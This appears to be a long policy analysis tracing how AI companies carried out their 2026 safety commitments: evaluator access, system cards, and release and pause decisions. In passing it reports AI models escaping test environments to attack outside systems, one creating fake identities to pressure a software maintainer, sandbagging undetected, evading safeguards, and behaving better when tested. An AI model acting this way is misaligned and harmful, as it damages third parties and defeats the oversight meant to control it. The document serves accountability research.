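| Accord: independent board committee | The full board and the trust receive risk reports | No such committee in the policy |
| Paris: defined responsibilities | The officer has a list of duties | No rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive |
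| Paris: adequate resources | The officer oversees "sufficient resources" | No figure |
| Paris: independent oversight | The trust receives regular briefings, can request an outside review and approves the reviewers | It approves the risk report itself only in the special case |
| Paris: reporting lines that protect researchers | The noncompliance policy | Covers breaches of one policy only |

The most important gap seems to me to be the lack of a team whose job is to find failures. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports and can object to them, which is a real check, but they have other jobs to do. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could see the complete reports. They now get a minimally redacted version because Anthropic judged some of the information too sensitive to share so widely.

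The outside-auditor gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic has also brought in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. The first layer has already been tested in practice. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases did not breach the accord because nobody had signed it yet, but a similar case in 2027 would count against the company.

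Everything in the middle column was in place before either text existed, so neither can have caused it. The gaps are more useful for tracing an effect. If Anthropic sets up an independent board safety committee, the accord will be a plausible cause, because the company had just agreed that it should have one and had not described one before. But its planned sale of shares to the public could also explain an independent committee that oversees safety. American stock exchanges require listed companies to have an independent audit committee, and Anthropic could give that committee responsibility for safety instead of creating a new one. The best place to check is the company's filing with the securities regulator, which has to describe its board committees.

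### Whether the staff have enough to work with

"Sufficient resources" is the vaguest part of the Seoul promise, but outsiders can look for evidence in headcount, computing power, the time allowed for tests, and who has left.

Headcounts are often less informative than they look. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39 per cent the year before and by 37 per cent so far that year. Those rates don't show how large the team was, or whether the rest of the company was growing faster. It would be more useful to compare the number of people working on dangerous-capability tests and safeguards with the number working on capabilities, on two dates. Companies also differ in whom they count as safety staff. People who filter abusive messages do valuable work, but a total that includes them doesn't show how many staff could tell the board whether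 a model would help someone make a pathogen.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. Outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise if it had published accounts of its computing use. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get what it needed.

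The promise was also smaller than people remember, because the words "to date" tied it to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised fifth would be only 2 per cent of the new total, and OpenAI could still have kept its word. A tracer who meets a similar promise should write down the share, what it is a share of, the period and who can refuse the team's requests. The last detail matters because a team can be allocated plenty of computing power that it isn't allowed to use.

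Time for testing is easier to measure, because companies leave dated records. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers just days to assess new models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could well be true of the automated tests, but it is less convincing for studies in which people have to learn a procedure, fail at it and try again.

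More time between tests can also make them better. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had let staff draw out the model's abilities more thoroughly. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. I think the delay broke the letter of the policy but was probably a good decision. The longer interval is harder to assess, since models now improve a great deal in six months. The main things to check are how long testers had the finished model before sign-off, and whether a launch date was already fixed when they started.

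A single departure is the weakest of the four, because people leave for money, for family or for more interesting work at a rival. A departure is stronger evidence if the post stays empty, if its next holder reports to someone more junior, or if several people responsible for the same risk leave within a few months.

### OpenAI's disputed reorganisation

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

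OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

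In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects such as biology and cyber, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement is still a team. An accurate note would read "reorganised in July 2026; disbandment reported and denied", and anyone who writes "dissolved" should add the denial. The reorganisation doesn't by itself break the Seoul promise, which requires roles and resources but doesn't require them to be in one team.

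The personnel changes are better grounds for concern. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, added that the company's ethics lead, its chief futurist Josh Achiam and its safety head Johannes Heidecke had all left recently. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, was moving to research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's previous top official for catastrophic risk had stepped down in April 2025. Scandinaro's new subject is important, and Jain may do the wider job very well, but when a post changes hands this often, whoever holds it is less likely to know why the company set a threshold where it did.

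### One safety team or many

Companies that break up a safety team usually say that safety work is stronger when it is spread across the company. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, when it described disbanding its Superalignment team as a way to integrate the members more deeply into its research. There is a reasonable case for this. A biologist who works beside the people training a model can raise a problem in the first week, while a separate team may not see the model until the launch date is set. Colleagues can also start to ignore a separate team.

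OpenAI's recent history gives this reply some support. The warnings that executives reportedly dismissed came while the Preparedness team was still a single unit, so having one team was not enough to make executives act on them.

Spreading safety work across teams has two drawbacks. First, a safety specialist inside a product team may have a manager who needs the product to ship. OpenAI's answer on reporting lines matters because leaders who report to a head of safety are better protected from that pressure than leaders who report to the head of a product. Second, some risks span several subjects. A model that hides its abilities in tests makes both the biology and the cyber results unreliable, and someone has to notice that the two problems have the same cause.

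The organisation chart won't settle which arrangement is stronger. Some evidence that would help is what happened before and after the change:

- Someone outside the product teams can still halt a release, and has done so since. If the only halts came before the reorganisation, and the models since have been at least as dangerous, that would suggest a loss of authority.
- One named person still signs an assessment across all the risks for each major model.
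- The time from first test to sign-off has stayed the same or grown as models have become more capable.
- The company's own staff find most of the serious problems. If outsiders start to find more of them, the spread-out teams are probably missing things.
- Safety staff get the computing power they ask for at least as often as before.

OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing anything about its models. The system card for each release could include the dates and the signatory, and the board committee could report once a year how many requests for computing power the company had refused. Until OpenAI publishes this information, outsiders can only compare system cards from before and after July 2026, and they would need several from each period to tell whether a difference came from a reorganisation or from a difficult model.

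## Following the promise of outside testing to actual access

AI companies have promised outside testing since the first White House pledge in July 2023, and most later declarations repeat the promise in some form. This promise is a good one to trace from start to finish because the testers don't work for the company and usually publish what they find, so anyone tracing it can compare the company's description of the access with the testers' own.

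### Government testers, from Bletchley to 2026

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, several governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for governments to help test new frontier models before and after release. The plan was separate from the Bletchley Declaration, and neither was binding. The UK had just set up an AI Safety Institute to run such tests, and the United States was setting up its own.

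The plan had an actor (the developer), an object (its next frontier model) and a deadline (the day of release). It left open how long the testers would have and what would happen if they found something alarming, but an outsider could at least ask whether the institute had seen a model before launch.

In April 2024, Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given the UK institute access to models before release, while Google DeepMind had given some. Anthropic and Meta had released major new models in the previous two months. An Anthropic co-founder told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. This had some merit, since the institute was less than six months old and a company has to settle contracts and security before it hands over an unreleased model.

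Within months of the promise, Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

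At least two of the three developers had therefore done what was announced at Bletchley, about a year late. The institutes jointly tested the models before release but published their reports afterwards, about four weeks later for Claude and two weeks later for o1, so the public couldn't use them to judge a release in advance. The institutes couldn't block a release either, because the agreements were voluntary and left the decision to the developers.

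Both institutes changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testing continued in 2026 and had become riskier. In one test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person who maintained software on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

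### What a test just before release can miss

Private evaluators, like the institutes, have often had only a short time to test a nearly finished model. For METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on the scores it received on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the text that went into the system card.

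Such tests come too late to prevent harm during internal use and have two further weaknesses, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that examining the final model could not have caught problems like the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the attack does support it.

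Some companies had already begun to let evaluators see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to get past the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny noted that METR had not verified this.

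### Embedded evaluators and their terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

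On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees received company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

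A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for studying how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to investigate whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller task, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

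The table sets these terms beside METR's short test of Mythos 5.1.

| Term | METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | METR inside Anthropic | The four assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | Internal tools and data, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | Limited to the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Timing | Ten business days, before release | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
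| Right to publish | A summary that Anthropic could edit | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Through Anthropic's edits, subject to METR's sign-off | Within preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Pay | None | None for the November assessment, apart from free use of models | To check in each assessor's conflict disclosures |
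| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The terms of OpenAI's pilot fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found the partners credible and the investigations valuable but agreed that the pilot does not meet the pledge. An employee who notices something odd in another department can ask about it, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to renegotiate that scope first. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, the fair entry for December 2026 is "partly carried out".

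One advantage of a narrow scope is that readers know what the assessor set out to examine. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo considers essential. If OpenAI refused Apollo some training records, for example, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions did not rest on them. Without that right, readers might not be able to tell that a report was based on poor access.

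Anthropic wrote the categories for redaction in advance, which prevents it from inventing a new reason when it dislikes a finding. But Anthropic also judges whether a given fact falls into a category, and an outsider can't contest that judgement without seeing the fact.

An evaluator who depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture, the consulting firm, to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one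 client, but its new line of business depends on AI companies inviting it in. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including through funding.

METR takes no fee, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free in its evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

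Gyges' other main objection was that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is correct, and Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners fails on this point. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't remove the examiner. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's leaders make the final decision about a model, whatever an evaluator thinks of it. An embedded evaluator can supply evidence for a gate decision and embarrass a company that ignores it. Whether that is a meaningful check depends a good deal on what the evaluator can publish, and METR's first large report from Anthropic gives some idea of what that includes.

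### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

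Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which might mean that the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'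 models.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Personal speed is a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an hour and still wait days for the training run.

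The clearest result of the access concerns an earlier document, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less definite. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

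The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because two is also the figure in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public sentence may have matched Anthropic's best guess in August, but it left out the doubt that a reader most needed to know about. Discovering this took an outsider who had read both versions of the report, because comparing the public version with public benchmarks could not have revealed it.

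Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but the reason Anthropic gave was a forecast, which differs from METR's point about the July models.

An earlier review is better evidence that METR can change what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found its evidence inadequate, but accepted its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. A staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review and an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections to the public report. The review came out about three months after the report, so it improved the public account of a risk Anthropic had already decided to take.

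### The evidence that stayed inside

Readers of the November assessment have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redaction categories may well be narrow, as the October terms suggest, and still include most of what matters for assessing the speed of research.

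Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details that speed up AI research would help the competitors whose speed worries people. But Anthropic would also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such details secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

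A committee of the British Parliament tested whether Anthropic would show the evidence to a public body in private. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide either the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

This refusal is hard to call a breach of paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's reasons fit both of the paragraph's exceptions, and the paragraph only recommends sharing further detail with trusted actors, including a company's home government. Anthropic's home government is the American one, and a parliamentary committee may not count as a trusted actor. The paragraph therefore entitles Britain to little, even though Britain hosted the first summit and tests Anthropic's models through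 its own institute.

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split was perhaps the most useful number METR could have given anyone who wants to know whether a company provides the "sufficient resources" promised in Seoul. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as secrecy or a lack of time. But an evaluator that depends on a company for data can't finish a check the company no longer supports. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

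METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Frontier developers want to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, so this will happen again. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably for this reason.

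More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against shared rules, but METR had to work out for itself what counts as a doubling of research speed, and a second team with the same data might have found a 1.5-fold increase. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in the method or use the evidence to develop a standard. That is a serious argument against relying on trusted evaluators alone, though in the short run the alternative may be a company's own report with no outside review.

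### Whether the declarations opened the door

The timing suggests that the autumn declarations did not produce Anthropic's arrangement. METR began its assessment on 12 August, and Amodei had pledged to embed evaluators by 12 September. The White House Accord, which included a layer of outside auditors or evaluators, followed on 29 September, and the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Anthropic announced the new access about nine weeks into METR's eleven-week assessment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the same sequence, saying that Anthropic committed first and the accord then "advocated similar steps".

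The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger rival cause. Amodei named it as one of two reasons for the September essay, along with how fast AI had started to speed up its own development. As with the Seoul commitments, part of the later text seems to describe something a signatory had already decided to do.

For OpenAI, the accord is a better candidate. Mowshowitz observed that the company presented its four agreements as a way of honouring the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. That account may be honest, but it may also be convenient, because a promise to work with outside evaluators is easier to meet than a promise of employee-level access. Altman's pledge came first and was a response to Anthropic's, so competition between the two companies probably played a part. The Paris Declaration can have contributed very little, because Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November,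 four days after Paris, and had negotiated conditions for its staff that would be hard to settle in that time.

The companies that signed only one of the two autumn texts will make a better comparison. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Declaration, while Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral AI did the reverse. If Google and Meta admit embedded evaluators during 2027 and the other three don't, the accord will look more influential than the Declaration. But Google and Meta had already given METR access to internal models in early 2026, so the new access would have to go further than that before any of it could be credited to the accord.

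## Comparing release and pause decisions with the written policy

The system card is usually the fullest public record of a company's decision to release a model and the evidence for it. A card that looks thorough can still leave out a test that the company's own policy calls for, so it is best read alongside the safety framework in force on the day of release.

### Reading a card beside the framework

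Anyone tracing a release needs to know which tests the framework called for, which ones the company reported, which version of the model it tested, what safeguards were running, who approved the release, and when the system card came out. The table covers most of these for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The middle column describes version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and the last column draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

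| Question | Version 2 of the framework | Record for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests? | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Results in all three |
| What level? | High or Critical, decided on all the evidence | Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement |
| Which version of the model? | Testers should draw out its full ability | Astra itself, plus a version that doesn't refuse for most of the hardest biology tests |
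| What safeguards? | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, during development as well as at release | Refusal training, misuse monitors, restricted access, monitoring of the model's own actions |
| Who signed off? | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | A recommendation and a leadership decision, with no names or dates |

OpenAI published the card on release day, 3 September. On 9 September it revised parts of the alignment section and removed a chart, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. It lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but anyone judging the release decision still needs the original text.

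The biology scores depended heavily on the model version. Astra often refused to answer, which can make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore reported a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Biology test for the High level | Bar | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
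| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra meets two thresholds on the plain scores and three on the adjusted ones, so the result of the experience test depends on how one treats refusals. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and treated Astra as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested early versions of Astra, left refused questions out of its count, so its percentages in the same card can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

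To assess Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI relied heavily on its experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of the flaws in training. The experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

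Irregular, a security company, had less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one. The two sets of results may be compatible, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet.

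Some requirements are easy to miss because they are outside the framework's main table of thresholds. One requires OpenAI to overcome or allow for sandbagging if a model has both the ability and the tendency to deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows ability much more clearly than tendency, so OpenAI can argue that the requirement did not apply. If it did apply, counting refusals as correct would not have met it, because a sandbagging model can give wrong answers instead of refusing.

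The card also shows where the safeguards don't apply. By default, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write code that proves a flaw is exploitable, but it completed 92 per cent through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. For hacking, the two kinds of access differ so much that a tracer should record which one a given result describes. The monitoring for unauthorised actions doesn't cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

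The record has the least detail on sign-off. The card summarises an internal safeguards report that informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI reports that it followed its procedure, but outsiders can't see whether anyone objected. The record does show that the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, had limited time and did not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.

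### Astra from warning to release

OpenAI's response to that summer's attack on Hugging Face overlapped with its decisions about Astra, although Astra was not involved in the attack. The table lists the events in order, based on OpenAI's posts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the incident | Paused some frontier work at once, and some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's |
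| 6 August | Concluded in the evening that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 7 August | Published the warning and paused internal Astra activities that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
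| 3 September | Released Astra and published the system card |

According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, only a limited set of organisations got access on the first day. Paying ChatGPT users and developers followed over the next few days.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, so it was still writing at least part of the standard after it had the model.

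OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to "slow down" until safeguards were in place, a milder requirement than the framework's own wording. Besides disputing that Astra had reached Critical by then, OpenAI could reasonably point out that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, which could take much less time than implementing them everywhere.

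The restart on 28 August is harder to check. It came four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI had listed many of the security requirements on 18 August and may well have finished the standard before the restart, but it hasn't published a dated standard that would prove this. It is fairest to record the pause as apparently consistent with the policy and the timing of the restart as unverifiable.

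The release is easier to compare with the policy, which lets OpenAI sell a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's did. The evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies also tried to get past the safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

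### Policy, incident or pressure

The incident probably caused the first pause. OpenAI stopped some frontier work immediately after the breach, before it had concluded anything about Astra's cyber level. Earlier in the week that OpenAI published the August warning, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Critical threshold therefore can't have started the slowdown.

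From 7 August, the threshold led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and evaluation runs, and to require the strictest security for work involving the model. The framework also gave the company a name for the problem and a reason to announce it. Without a published Critical level, OpenAI might have tightened security quietly and released Astra a few weeks later than planned. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

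The causes of the long hold on the largest training run are harder to separate. On 18 August, OpenAI cited the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. It also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so it was not only following the framework.

There is less evidence for outside pressure. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies that week, but it had not settled basic questions such as how long a review would take. OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible while officials were writing the rules. After a public breach, it also had customers and competitors to think about, and a pause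 would have been easier to explain than at most other times.

The declarations are the least likely of the possible causes. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers almost exactly this case, but OpenAI's August warning, its later post on pacing and its September announcement don't mention Seoul. The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration did not yet exist. The Seoul commitments may have helped keep a halt rule in the framework, but there is no sign that they influenced what OpenAI did in August.

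### The leaders' support for a slower pace

The leaders of four large developers backed a slower pace on 12 September, nine days after Astra's release. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Amodei published his essay in the morning and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

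Some of these statements are much easier to check than others. Amodei had made a specific commitment to embedded evaluators, and Altman soon made a similar one. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Neither Musk nor Hassabis made a promise that he could later be shown to have broken, so someone tracing these declarations should record their posts as support and look for a commitment elsewhere.

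Political pressure is a plausible reason for the timing. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

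Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. This limits how much the September statements promised, because a company could support pacing in general and still decide it was too late to slow down whenever a Chinese competitor seemed close.

Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed the delay to an internal model that had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That is a more direct cause than anything Altman wrote on 12 September. The incident also shows that the controls OpenAI added in August did not stop every incident of this kind.

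### Anthropic's withheld model and delayed training

Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models, its most capable at hacking, from general access until June 2026, when it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, told Axios at the launch that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative", which sounds more like a choice than a rule the company had to follow.

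Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require the company to hold Mythos back because of the model's hacking skills. The current version has no cyber threshold, so the policy could have required this only if an earlier version had one. Anthropic had also dropped its pause pledge in February, but it was restricting Mythos a few months later anyway.

Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos than its policy required. That is better than falling short of the policy, but restraint that no policy requires is easier to abandon. Anthropic could have opened Mythos to everyone in May without breaking a published rule or having to explain a change of policy. Anyone tracing its procedures should count the decision not to do so in its favour, but not treat it as evidence of a procedure that will work next time.

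In the second case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would slow down. News reports differed on what the company had decided. According to Lotz, Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

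Both reports could be right, but they describe separate decisions. A company can delay pre-training and still release a model it has already trained, or pause releases and keep training. Anyone tracing these decisions should take each one from Amodei's own essay and record it separately, with its own end date. Otherwise someone may later credit Anthropic with a promise it never made, or accuse it of breaking that promise.

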